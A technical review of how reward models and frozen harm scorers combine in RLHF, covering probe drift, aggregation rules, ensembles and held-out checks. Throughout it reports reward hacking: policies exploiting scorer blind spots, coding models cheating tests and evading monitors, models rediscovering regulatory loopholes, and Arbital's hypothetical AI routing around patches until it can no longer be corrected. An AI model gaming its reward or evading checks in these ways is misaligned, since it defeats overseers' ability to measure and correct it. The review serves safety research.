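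The drift is worse when training uses the probe's score as its objective, because changing the features can then directly reduce the measured harm. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained language models to lower the score of a harmfulness probe, with a penalty for drift on ordinary instructions. With a frozen probe, the activations moved across the probe's boundary but most of the harmful behaviour remained. When the researchers kept refitting the probe on the current activations, harmful behaviour fell substantially and general ability stayed about the same.

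Refitting the probe didn't require new judgements about harm. The researchers froze a set of 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, then recomputed the activations and refitted the probe's weights as the model changed. The resulting models were harmless, but they rarely refused. Instead, they often reinterpreted a dangerous request as a harmless one. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish".

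### Protecting the judgements instead of the weights

Balogh turns this idea into a rule with a guarantee. A learned output layer, called the readout, decides which actions the agent may take, and the features beneath it also serve another task that keeps learning. After each proposed training step, the rule looks for a new readout that still gives the right verdict on every protected example. The new readout must meet two conditions:

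- Every score must be at least a margin m on the correct side of zero.
- The readout's weights must have a total size (Euclidean norm) of at most B.

If no such readout exists, the rule tries half the step, then a quarter, and so on. If none of these works, it rejects the step.

The bound on the weights matters because a readout can separate nearly identical features only by magnifying tiny differences. If the features of a harmful and a harmless action are a distance D apart, the readout needs weights of size at least 2m/D to separate them with margin m. With a margin of 0.5, the minimum is 1 when D is 1 and 100 when D is 0.01. At a weight size of 100, a small disturbance in the features could reverse the verdict. Limiting the weight size to B ensures that no disturbance smaller than m/B can reverse a protected verdict.

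Balogh tested the rule in two tiny simulated worlds, the water world and one in which the agent answers people's requests. The second task was designed to push the features of harmless and harmful speech together. Each of the three runs included 120 proposed steps. With the rule, all 48 protected kinds of action kept the right verdict, and the error on the second task fell from 0.21–0.25 to 0.03–0.05.

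Without the repair, the number of wrong verdicts peaked at 18, 6 and 4 in the three runs. Two of the final systems were too strict, forbidding every available action in 126 and 18 of the 162 situations tested. The third permitted 18 harmful choices of speech. A readout with fixed weights can therefore become stricter or looser, depending on how the features change.

Balogh also tried keeping the readout fixed and allowing only feature changes that preserved its verdicts. This was just as safe, but it rejected 108 to 112 of the 120 steps and made little progress on the conflicting part of the training. In one run, the repair rule rejected only 72 of 120.

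The guarantee depends on a complete list of protected examples. Balogh's worlds are small enough for an exact model to label every kind of action, and the network receives a description that already sorts actions into those kinds. Nobody can list every kind of answer a chatbot might give, so in a language model the rule would protect the listed examples, but verdicts on other answers could still drift.

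The source of the readout's training signal matters too. In another experiment, Balogh mixed in a signal that labelled everything acceptable. If this signal has a weight of f, an action with a frozen grade of g ends up with a learned grade of

(1 − f) · g + f

The agent permits actions graded 0.5 or higher. It permits a missed request (grade 0.2) once f reaches 0.375 and poisoning (grade 0) once f reaches 0.5, even though the table of harms stays frozen.

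In these runs, with f between 0.40 and 0.55, the readout began to permit wrong actions after 11 to 27 updates. The agent chose them more than once in a thousand decisions only after 140 to 562 updates, when its policy had found them. Developers who monitored only harm would have noticed the problem long after the protection had gone.

### Fitting separately, restricting the reward and freezing the features

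The simplest defence against cancellation is to fit the learned term without the penalty and ask raters only about helpfulness, as Dai and colleagues do in Safe RLHF. In the sedative example, the learned lead then stays at 2 whether β is 4 or 40, so raising β has its intended effect again.

The raters' question has to match this division. If the developers ask which answer is better overall and 73% choose the reckless one, a separate fit gives it a lead of 1 point. The raters have already marked it down for danger, so subtracting another 4 points counts the harm twice. That makes the system more cautious than the raters, which is safer than cancellation but loses some useful answers. Separate fitting stops the learned reward from growing in response to the penalty, but it doesn't stop helpfulness raters from liking harmful detail.

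Restricting the reward class offers less protection than it seems to if the developers still fit the total score. Suppose the reward can depend only on completeness, with a single learned weight. Half of the comparisons pit a useful answer against a cautious one, and the other half pit a reckless answer against the cautious one. In each half, 73% of raters reject the cautious answer. The reward can't give credit for harm directly, so the fit matches these preferences by scaling up the whole reward. With β at 4, the best fit raises the weight on completeness from 1 to about 2.3, and the reckless answer scores 0.6 higher than the cautious one. With β at 40, the weight rises to about 20.2, and the reckless answer still beats the cautious one.

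A calibration check on pairs of equally safe answers would easily detect this failure. At a weight of 20.2, the model predicts that nearly everyone prefers the useful answer to the cautious one, but only 73% do. Limiting the weight would prevent the problem.

Developers can use the same safe pairs to measure k and b after any refit. Suppose the cautious, useful and reckless answers used to score 1, 2 and 3, and now score 1.5, 3 and 6. The first two have a harm score of zero, and the gap between them has grown from 1 to 1.5, so k is 1.5. Stretching alone would have raised the reckless answer to 4.5, which is 1.5 below its new score, so b is also 1.5. Restoring the original balance requires a weight of kβ + b, or 7.5. With real data, developers would estimate k and b from many answers, and the accuracy of the estimates would depend on the harm scores and on the assumption that the change was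 linear.

The most reliable way to stop a scorer from drifting is to keep the whole scorer as a separate network and freeze its features along with its output layer. It then gives the same text the same harm score however much the policy changes, but the second network takes extra memory and computing time. This works for scorers that read finished answers, but not for a probe meant to monitor the policy's own activations, because those have to change when the policy learns.

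Freezing only the safety-related parts of a shared model has a mixed record. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes a method called SPPFT that freezes a group of middle layers important for safety and trains the rest, including the earlier layers that feed into them. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) froze individual neurons that mattered most for safety, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions. This preserved safety only with 10 training examples and more than half of the identified neurons frozen. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning builds new routes around the frozen neurons.

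Choosing updates that avoid the safety-related directions may not work for long either. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that training on an unrelated task can start at right angles to those directions and still bend towards them because of the curvature of that task's loss.

Limiting the total movement of the features is also a poor substitute for freezing them. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports experiments in which harmful fine-tuning restored dangerous abilities even though it moved the features less than harmless fine-tuning did. The paper instead proposes keeping the model's final hidden states close to those of a frozen copy.

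Freezing more of a model reduces how much it can learn. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) concludes that freezing safety-critical parameters maintains basic safety but inherently limits how well the model adapts. A separate harm scorer largely avoids this trade-off, because the policy's own features can still change.

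## Combining reward models when harm is scored separately

The score from a separate harm scorer keeps its meaning while the policy learns, but developers still have to combine it with the learned rewards, and the rule they choose determines how much the harm score counts. They also need a way to check whether low harm scores in training mean the answers have become less harmful.

### Two meanings of "held out"

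"Holding out" harm criteria can mean keeping them out of the learned mixture, for example by fitting the reward model to helpfulness alone and scoring harm separately. Developers still train the policy to lower its harm score, so a falling score may mean that the answers are safer or that the policy has learned to give harmful answers that the scorer misses.

Scoring harm separately can also mean keeping a harm measure out of training and using it only to grade the results. The policy then can't learn to exploit that measure's mistakes. If the training score improves while the held-out score gets worse, the policy has probably learned to exploit the training scorer.

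A held-out check makes the policy safer only if someone acts on the result, and it becomes less reliable with repeated use. Developers who pick the best of 20 versions by their held-out score are in effect training on it. Detecting rare harms also requires large samples, since a policy that causes harm in 1% of its answers has a 5% chance of producing 300 safe ones in a row.

### What rescaling does to each rule

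Suppose a careful answer scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, while a risky answer scores 0.9 and 0.6. A refit then multiplies every helpfulness score by k. The table shows which answer wins under four rules. One of them, the switch, uses an answer's safety score if it is below 0.7 and its helpfulness score otherwise.

| Rule | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Careful, 0.63 to 0.53 | Tie at 0.75 | Risky, 1.65 to 1.25 |
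| Minimum | Risky, 0.45 to 0.25 | Risky, 0.6 to 0.5 | Careful, 1.0 to 0.6 |
| Product | Risky, 0.27 to 0.25 | Risky, 0.54 to 0.50 | Risky, 1.62 to 1.50 |
| Switch | Risky, 0.6 to 0.25 | Risky, 0.6 to 0.5 | Careful, 1.5 to 0.6 |

An average behaves like a fixed penalty, so a larger k favours the risky answer. Averaging also lets the other scores outweigh the harm score. Suppose a developer averages five scores between 0 and 1, and a harmful answer scores 1 point lower than a safe answer on safety but 0.3 higher on each of the other four. The harmful answer gets the higher average, because 4 × 0.3 is more than 1. With only three other scorers, it would have had the lower average. Adding a scorer can therefore weaken the safety term even if nobody rescales the scores.

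A minimum reacts to k in the opposite direction. At k = 0.5 the helpfulness scores are so small that the safety scores have no effect. At k = 3 only the safety scores matter, so the rule can't distinguish a useful safe answer from a mediocre one. Shifting the scores also matters, because if all the helpfulness scores are negative, as Bradley–Terry scores can be, the minimum never uses a safety score between 0 and 1. A minimum gives safety a meaningful veto only if both scores use the same units, such as the probability that a reviewer would accept the answer.

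With a product, k doesn't change which answer wins, since both totals grow by the same factor. But a product still trades safety for helpfulness, and here the risky answer wins at every scale. An answer with a safety score of 0.6 beats a fully safe one whenever it is more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as helpful. Squaring the safety score would make the rule stricter, and the careful answer would win by 0.50 to 0.32. A product, like a reward given only to safe answers, needs helpfulness scores that never fall below zero.

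With a switch, k affects comparisons between an answer scored on safety and one scored on helpfulness, but not which scorer is used for each answer. At k = 1 the risky answer falls below the threshold but still wins, because its safety score of 0.6 is higher than the careful answer's helpfulness score of 0.5. Developers can fix this by giving every answer below the threshold a score lower than any possible helpfulness score.

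*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a weighted sum in which secondary terms outweighed the main goal. The reward for a search agent combined the correctness of its answers with four terms for good behaviour, such as supporting answers with retrieved text and avoiding repeated searches. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma stopped the decline by multiplying the behaviour terms by a factor that is zero for a wrong answer and grows with correctness. This evidence comes from one developer's runs on one kind of agent, and the term that was outweighed was correctness, not safety. Verma also warns that this factor provides no guidance if almost every attempt fails. Multiplying helpfulness by safety has the same weakness.

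### Llama 2's switch

Meta trained its Llama 2 chatbots by switching between two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, each giving scores between 0 and 1 (*Llama 2*, 2023). Training used the safety score if the developers had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe answers, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The tags were meant to cover some of the rest. If an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt scored 0.3 for safety, its reward would come from the helpfulness model, which might well score it highly. On tagged prompts, the helpfulness score had no effect, so rescaling it could not make it outweigh safety. The reward for those prompts also did not favor a useful safe answer over an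 empty one unless the safety model happened to score it higher.

On untagged prompts, rescaling the helpfulness scores could still rank an unsafe answer above a safe one. Suppose a safe but unhelpful answer has a raw helpfulness score of −1, which becomes 0.27 on the scale from 0 to 1. That is higher than the score of any answer below the safety threshold. If a refit doubles the raw score to −2, the converted score drops to 0.12, and the answer ranks below an unsafe one with a safety score of 0.14. After combining the scores, Meta converted them back to an unbounded scale and standardised them, mainly to balance them against the drift penalty. Both steps preserve the order of the answers, so neither would correct the reversal.

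Meta also checked its chatbots against a more general reward model, trained on various public datasets, to see whether its own reward models' scores had diverged from human preferences. It saw no divergence and suggested that frequent updates to the reward models might have helped. This check was independent of Meta's own preference data, but it measured general quality, not harm specifically.

### Rule-based rewards

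In their work on rule-based rewards at OpenAI, Mu and colleagues froze the helpfulness model and learned the weights on the safety rules. They trained the helpfulness model on comparisons that contained no requests for unsafe content. They had found that human safety rankings could reflect annotators' own assumptions. In one experiment, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help users in other regions.

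The design adds the rule scores to the helpfulness score, so it has the usual fixed-penalty problem unless the developers refit the weights after each change to the helpfulness model. Refitting the weights on the synthetic answers would be safer than fitting them to raters' overall preferences, because the written policy determines how those answers are ranked.

Mu and colleagues compared systems using an F1 score that combines safety and usefulness. Rule-based rewards scored 97.1, the helpfulness model alone 95.8, and a system trained on human safety feedback 91.7. The human-feedback system was about as safe as the rule-based one but refused many more harmless requests. The result depends heavily on the grader. The largest grader tested averaged 93.6% accuracy on the yes-or-no propositions, and the smallest only 43.8%.

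### OpenAI's safe-completion reward

OpenAI later used a product. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind GPT-5's safety training, with the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both lie between 0 and 1. Severe or definite violations of the content policy get a safety score of 0, borderline ones score in between, and fully compliant answers get 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. Indirect helpfulness matters because if the reward were just the product of the two scores, a refusal with no helpfulness would get 0, the same as a severe violation.

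Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy. The formula is strict about severe violations, which can never score above 0, but not about borderline ones. As the table showed, when the scores are multiplied, a more helpful answer with a safety score of 0.6 can rank above a fully safe one.

They compared the method with refusal training, which teaches a model either to comply or to refuse. One comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training, and the other used two released models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. Automatic graders judged four answers from each model to each of about 9,000 prompts taken from ChatGPT use.

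GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and by 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, the new method improved safety on dual-use prompts. Safety stayed similar on other prompts, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Safe answers to malicious prompts became more helpful by over 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4.

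The graders for these results applied the same content policy that guided training, but two further tests used graders that did not see the policy. In one, an automatic grader rated the severity of unsafe answers. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the other, three to five people reviewed each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts.

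| Human review | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled comparison and by half between the released models. This is good evidence that the whole method works, but it doesn't show how much multiplying the two scores contributed. The safe-completion models also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning, and Yuan and colleagues didn't train a version that added the scores or took their minimum.

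### Learned gates over frozen scorers

All the rules so far are fixed formulas, but a developer can also train a network, called a gate, to choose the weights. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) describes how the reward model ArmoRM does this. Its developers first train a separate output for each attribute, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, to predict numerical ratings. They then freeze those outputs and train a gate on human preferences using the Bradley–Terry loss. In Dorka's own version, the gate reads only the prompt and produces mixing weights that sum to 1.

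Although the harm scorer is frozen here, the gate can still shrink the harm term's weight to fit the raters' choices, however large the penalty, like the vanishing gate in Clark and colleagues' experiments. Refitting the gate does correct for rescaling of the helpfulness scores. If 73% of raters prefer the reckless sedative answer and the penalty is 4, the gate gives the harm term a weight of 1/6 when that answer's helpfulness lead is 2 and 1/2 when it is 6, so the reckless answer leads by 1 point overall in both cases.

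Such gates predict preferences well. On the safety part of RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models rank pairs of answers correctly, Dorka reports 92.2% for ArmoRM, 91.1% for the new version and 87.8% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size. But agreement with the benchmark's rankings doesn't show whether the harm output keeps enough weight on prompts where raters tend to like harmful answers.

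Dorka's version predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, so the scores can be combined cautiously. Training can use the average of −e^(−λr), where r is the score and λ (not the multiplier here) controls how cautious the rule is. This penalises answers that some people would consider very bad. Multiplying all the scores by k has the same effect as multiplying λ by k, so a larger reward scale makes the rule more cautious.

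### ENCORE and uninformative rules

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, prove a theorem about what preference fitting does to the weights of separate safety rules. Suppose the total score is a weighted sum of rule scores. Each comparison then changes a rule's weight in proportion to

(remaining prediction error) × (rule's score for the preferred answer − its score for the rejected answer)

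If the rule scores rejected answers higher as often as it scores preferred ones higher, and its scores are unrelated to the errors left by the other rules, the changes to its weight average out to zero. A weight that starts near zero therefore stays there. With enough training and data, the starting point matters little, because adding random noise to the total can only make the fit worse.

A rule can measure harm accurately without helping to predict raters' choices. If raters never notice whether an answer reveals a private address, even a perfect privacy rule will get almost no weight when the weights are fitted to their choices. Developers who want that rule to count have to set its weight some other way.

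ENCORE, which Li, Chen and colleagues propose, weights each rule by the entropy H of its scores, without fitting the weights to preferences. Entropy is low when most answers get the same score and high when the scores are spread evenly. Each rule's weight is proportional to e^(−H/2), so a rule whose entropy is higher by 1 gets 61% as much weight. Across ten safety rules, those with higher entropy agreed less often with human preferences, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on two datasets.

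The theorem supports this less directly than Li, Chen and colleagues suggest, because it concerns uninformative rules, and a rule with high entropy could spread its scores evenly and still rank every pair correctly. A rule that gives every answer the same score has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, yet it can't affect any comparison. The researchers mention constant scores but consider them unlikely. For rare harms, however, nearly constant scores are normal, and the formula helps. A rule against assisting cybercrime might penalise one answer in a thousand, and ENCORE would give it a large weight, whereas preference fitting would have very few examples to learn from.

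| Way of combining ten safety rules | RewardBench safety accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 84.2% |
| Equal weights | 85.5% |
| Learned gate | 86.0% |
| ENCORE | 88.5% |

ENCORE's lead over the gate comes almost entirely from one of the five categories, Do Not Answer, where it scored 91.9% and the gate scored 77.2%. The gate did slightly better on harmless requests that a model should answer. In a second experiment, on another base model, the reported scores are 83.1% for ENCORE and 77.7% for equal weights. But ENCORE's five category scores there are identical to those in a separate experiment with a different base model, where its reported average is 87.3%, so at least one of those rows must contain an error.

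ENCORE doesn't protect against rescaling. Multiplying one rule's scores by k leaves their entropy unchanged, since answers that had equal scores still do. The rule's weight therefore stays the same, and its contribution is multiplied by k.

### Should the weights depend on the request?

In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that no fixed balance between helpfulness and harmlessness suits every request. A model that answers questions about images may refuse harmless requests if safety always has a high weight, and help with dangerous ones if the weight is always low. They had GPT-4o rate answers for helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2 and choose how to weight the two for each request. A purely informational question could get a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and a neutral one could get 0.5 on each. They then trained a reward model to reproduce both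 ratings and the weighted total.

They measured how often each of three designs ranked pairs of answers in the same order as these labels. On pairs whose labels differed by at least 2 points, a model with one overall score got 79.1% right. Freezing separate helpfulness and harmlessness outputs and training a small network to combine them raised this to 85.5%, and training everything together raised it to 96.3%. Joint training also raised accuracy in ranking harmlessness itself from 87.9% to 92.6%. This is evidence that freezing reduces accuracy. But the labels include GPT-4o's choice of weights, so the test measures how well each design reproduces those choices and doesn't show whether they were wise.

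The trained policies were also safer. On one seven-billion-parameter model, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 48.8% to 31.7%. On a test where a harmless image and a harmless question combine into a dangerous request, the share of safe answers rose from 38.8% to 63.5%. Some of the improvement came from an earlier training stage that taught the model to recognise risky images. Without that stage, 38.8% of jailbreak attempts succeeded and 59.9% of answers on the second test were safe. Wen and colleagues' method also beat a multiplier method that used their reward models, but they didn't test the same system with fixed weights, so the benefit of adapting the weights is uncertain.

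A wrong weight can completely remove the protection that a separate harmlessness score provides. Suppose a reckless answer is rated 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, a cautious one is rated 0 and 2, and the two weights sum to 1. With equal weights, the cautious answer scores 1 and the reckless one scores 0. Once the weight on helpfulness passes two-thirds, the reckless answer scores higher, and at a weight of 1 the harmlessness rating has no effect.

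Users also control the wording that such weights depend on. Yuan and colleagues show that o3 answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material at a distance but refused a slightly more suspicious version asking for the same information. Users could manipulate a learned weight in the same way. I think it is better to let the context adjust the balance within limits that the developers freeze. In this example, a minimum weight of just over one-third on harmlessness would keep the cautious answer's score higher for every request.

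### What ensembles can and cannot fix

Developers can also combine several models meant to measure the same thing into an ensemble. Averaging makes more sense here, because differences between the models partly reflect random errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reviews earlier findings on these ensembles. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, where a policy's reward keeps rising after its answers have stopped improving. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that ensembles don't eliminate the problem, because policies can still exploit mistakes that all the members share. Ensembles helped more when their members already differed before reward training than when they differed only in that training.

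*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the reward models in an ensemble are right on average, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of models. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many models. The result doesn't cover mistakes the models share, which are likely when developers build them all from one base model.

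Afrin and Shihab quantify the effect of shared mistakes. If J scorers have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5 between scorers, averaging five reduces the variance only to 0.6σ², and no number of scorers can reduce it below 0.5σ². In one experiment, four real reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

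They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every member rates an answer 0.3 too high, the scores agree just as closely as they would if the answer really were that much better. Disagreement among the members can therefore reveal only individual mistakes. Detecting shared errors requires outside evidence, such as human review or an exact test of correctness. An outside judge also makes errors, and Afrin and Shihab show that its random errors look exactly like a mistake shared by the whole ensemble. Using two outside judges with independent errors makes it possible to distinguish the judges' random errors from the ensemble's shared mistake.

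Their largest comparison used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. The ensemble overestimated the chosen answers less than single models did, and chose correct answers slightly more often. Taking the minimum score or using fitted weights did not clearly beat a plain average. However, only 3% of the answers were correct, so the test could hardly have detected modest differences.

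Scale matters in ensembles too, so Afrin and Shihab use separate data to put the scores on a common scale before averaging them.

Averaging harm scores can also be too lenient. Suppose five harm scorers rate the reckless sedative answer, and only one detects the danger. The average harm is 0.2, which subtracts 0.8 points at a penalty weight of 4, so the reckless answer beats the cautious one by 2.2 to 1. Using the highest harm score restores the full penalty but causes more false alarms. If each scorer independently flags 5% of harmless answers, about 23% of harmless answers will get at least one flag. Neither rule helps if all five scorers miss the danger.

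Selecting the best of many answers makes such misses more serious. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that discard answers a learned safety filter rejects and return the highest-scoring of the rest. If 1% of accepted answers are unsafe, a set of 100 accepted answers contains at least one unsafe answer 63% of the time. A reward model that scores harmful detail highly would then tend to rank that answer first.

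### Checks kept out of training

The most detailed evidence on held-out checks comes from training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade each answer. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weaker judge and regularly had a stronger one grade its answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

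They reduced the problem by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's average score from 50.4% to as much as 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. It didn't stop the decline, which was still 16 to 18 points on science questions.

This technique drops each criterion only temporarily, so none is held out of training. Applying it to a harm penalty would be dangerous. In the group of nine cautious answers and one reckless one, the reckless answer's advantage under joint standardisation is −3 with the penalty and +3 without it. If the penalty were dropped half the time, the advantage would average zero, and training would not discourage the reckless answer on average. Developers who use this method should exempt the safety term.

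*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used held-out judges to separate two causes of failure. In the first test, three stronger models used the same rubric as the training judge. At each check, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three models rejected. With a weak training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with a strong one it stayed between 15% and 21%.

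In the second test, judges compared answers without the rubric. They preferred the original model's answers, even when a strong judge had guided training, while judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's. The trained model covered more of the rubric's points but had become less accurate, concise and relevant. A better judge using the same rubric would not have detected these declines, because the rubric didn't cover them. A harm check therefore needs to vary the criteria as well as the judge.

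None of these experiments leaves a harm criterion out of training and then measures that harm. The rubrics concern medical and scientific quality, Afrin and Shihab use mathematics, and RewardBench tests how reward models rank existing answers, not what a policy learns from those reward models. Yuan and colleagues come closest, because their reviewers and severity grader never saw the content policy. But their training reward covered the same broad kinds of harm, and their published results compare finished models, so the results can't show whether the training score and the independent judgements diverged during training. A direct test would leave one kind of harm, such as privacy violations, out of the reward and track it with a separate scorer throughout training.

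## Behaviour that escapes the frozen harm scorer

In most of the failures so far, the harm scorer scored the answer correctly, but its score counted for too little. Developers could fix that by changing a weight, a limit or a combining rule. These fixes don't work when the scorer gives a harmful answer a score of zero, because zero times any weight is still zero.

### A third answer

Suppose the chatbot has a third possible answer to the sedative question. This answer gives the same dangerous schedule as the reckless answer, but the frozen scorer rates it as harmless. The unflagged answer is slightly less complete than the reckless one, so its learned reward is 2.9.

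| Answer | Learned reward r | True harm | Scored harm c | r − 4c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reckless | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Unflagged | 2.9 | 1 | 0 | 2.9 |

With a fixed penalty, the reckless answer totals 3 − β. The unflagged answer beats the cautious answer at every β, and beats the reckless answer when β is above 0.1. Below 0.1, the reckless answer wins. The best policy therefore does the same true harm at every weight.

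A multiplier does no better. With a harm limit of 0.1 and no penalty for drift, the best permitted policy gives the reckless answer 10% of the time and the unflagged one 90%. Measured harm is 0.1, while true harm is 1. The multiplier λ settles at 0.1, which is the extra reward the reckless answer offers over the unflagged one, compared with 2 when there were only two answers. A developer monitoring λ would see it fall, which normally means that harm has become less rewarding.

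A hard constraint rules out the reckless answer. Of the other two, training favours the unflagged one because its reward is higher. Giving scored harm strict priority over reward leads to the same result, because the two remaining answers tie on scored harm and reward then decides between them.

A drift penalty helps only while training is gentle. Suppose the reference model gives the unflagged answer 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two answers. With β = 4, the trained policy gives the unflagged answer 11% of the time at η = 1, 47% at η = 0.5 and 98% at η = 0.25.

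*hacktrace* (2026) shows the difference between too small a weight and an inadequate scorer. It trained a coding model with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times a monitor's estimate that the model had cheated. A cheat that the monitor detects with certainty earns 1 − λ and an honest failure earns 0, so the honest failure earns more only when λ exceeds 1. At λ = 10, the best monitor reduced cheating to 1.5% of attempts. With longer training at λ = 1, the paper's own monitor left no cheating, but a rival monitor based on self-reports left 50.9%, although both had the same weight and training labels.

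### Nearest unblocked strategies

Developers who discover the unflagged answer can add a rule against it. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, argues that such patches will keep failing. If a system's search favours some behaviour X and the programmers penalise X, the next-best option is often a similar behaviour that achieves the same result without triggering the penalty.

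The article describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. When the programmers make it more capable, its options include giving people heroin, so they subtract 100 points for that. The AI turns to cocaine, then to a new drug that isn't on any list. Broader rules lead it to plan a separate machine that administers the heroin, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign. Each patch works until the AI gains new options. It finds a way to make human brains produce their own opiates only after it has become so capable that the programmers can no longer edit it against its will.

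The argument has three premises:

- The system searches for whatever satisfies a criterion, so whatever made X attractive can also make its neighbours attractive.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours. In noughts and crosses, a designer can check every square, but nobody can check every drug or every answer a chatbot might write.
- The system has no complete definition of what people value. Chess programs don't need endless patches, because the rules define a win exactly.

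More capable optimisers make the problem worse because programmers can test a patch only against the options the system has found so far. The classifier in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* misses only 1.5% of harmful answers, but if its misses are independent, there is a 95% chance that it misses at least one of 200 harmful answers that earn high reward, and training then concentrates on whatever it missed.

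Arbital recommends permitting only categories of behaviour that people have approved, instead of everything that isn't prohibited. That would exclude the unflagged answer unless someone had approved it, but also many good answers that nobody has reviewed. A learned classifier could extend the approved list, but its mistakes would let some harmful answers through, as the frozen scorer's do.

A critic in the article's comments agrees that maximising something while ruling out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty "looks totally doomed". The critic concludes that sensible developers won't build advanced systems that way, so the problem applies to one kind of design and not to advanced AI in general. But much of the work discussed here uses a learned reward minus a harm penalty as its objective, which is close to the design the critic rejects.

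Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed making the system learn from its patches. In Armstrong's example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owner forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one, and the owner has to forbid each colour in turn. The robot could instead infer what these patches have in common and stop breaking vases altogether. Armstrong left open whether enough patches could teach a system restrictions very different from the patches themselves, and whether it might learn to manipulate people instead.

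The proposal works best when the intended rule is simpler than the loophole. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a rule that lists colours, so a learner biased towards simple rules will probably find it. But if people deliver the reward by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits all the data.

### Patches in practice

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) test the nearest-unblocked argument most directly, in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They studied reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against a test suite with three known weaknesses. Once the model was exploiting these weaknesses in about 40% of its answers, they copied it and continued training the copies under different rewards. In each of three copies, they closed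 two of the weaknesses and left one open. Sixty steps later, these copies were exploiting the open weakness in 49% to 61% of their answers, and it accounted for 85% to 91% of all their hacking.

Beigi and colleagues switched another copy of the model to a complete test suite, which cut hacking to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. The model's ability to recognise and explain such exploits, measured by direct questions, hardly changed. When they brought back the flawed tests, hacking passed 25% after 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original training. The correct scorer had suppressed hacking without removing the underlying ability. Because the researchers chose the weaknesses in advance, the experiment can't show how often a model would find new ones.

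In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested a longer series of patches. They built 72 simulated regulatory systems, in which a model proposes plans and a frozen simulator scores the results. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, they added a written patch, and any later plan that violated a patch earned nothing. In the 32 systems based on real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that regulators had later closed. A model that received the growing list of patches but whose weights stayed fixed found 43%, so hints from the patches don't fully explain the trained model's result.

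Liu and colleagues also multiplied the simulator's penalties by factors from 0 to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many the model found. They continued the experiment for 100 rounds in five systems, and new loopholes accumulated throughout. The highest scores usually came early, and many later loopholes earned less, so the patches limited the gains. The patches often failed because they prohibited particular wording but left the underlying mechanism intact. Language models acted as both simulator and judge, although the judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled cases.

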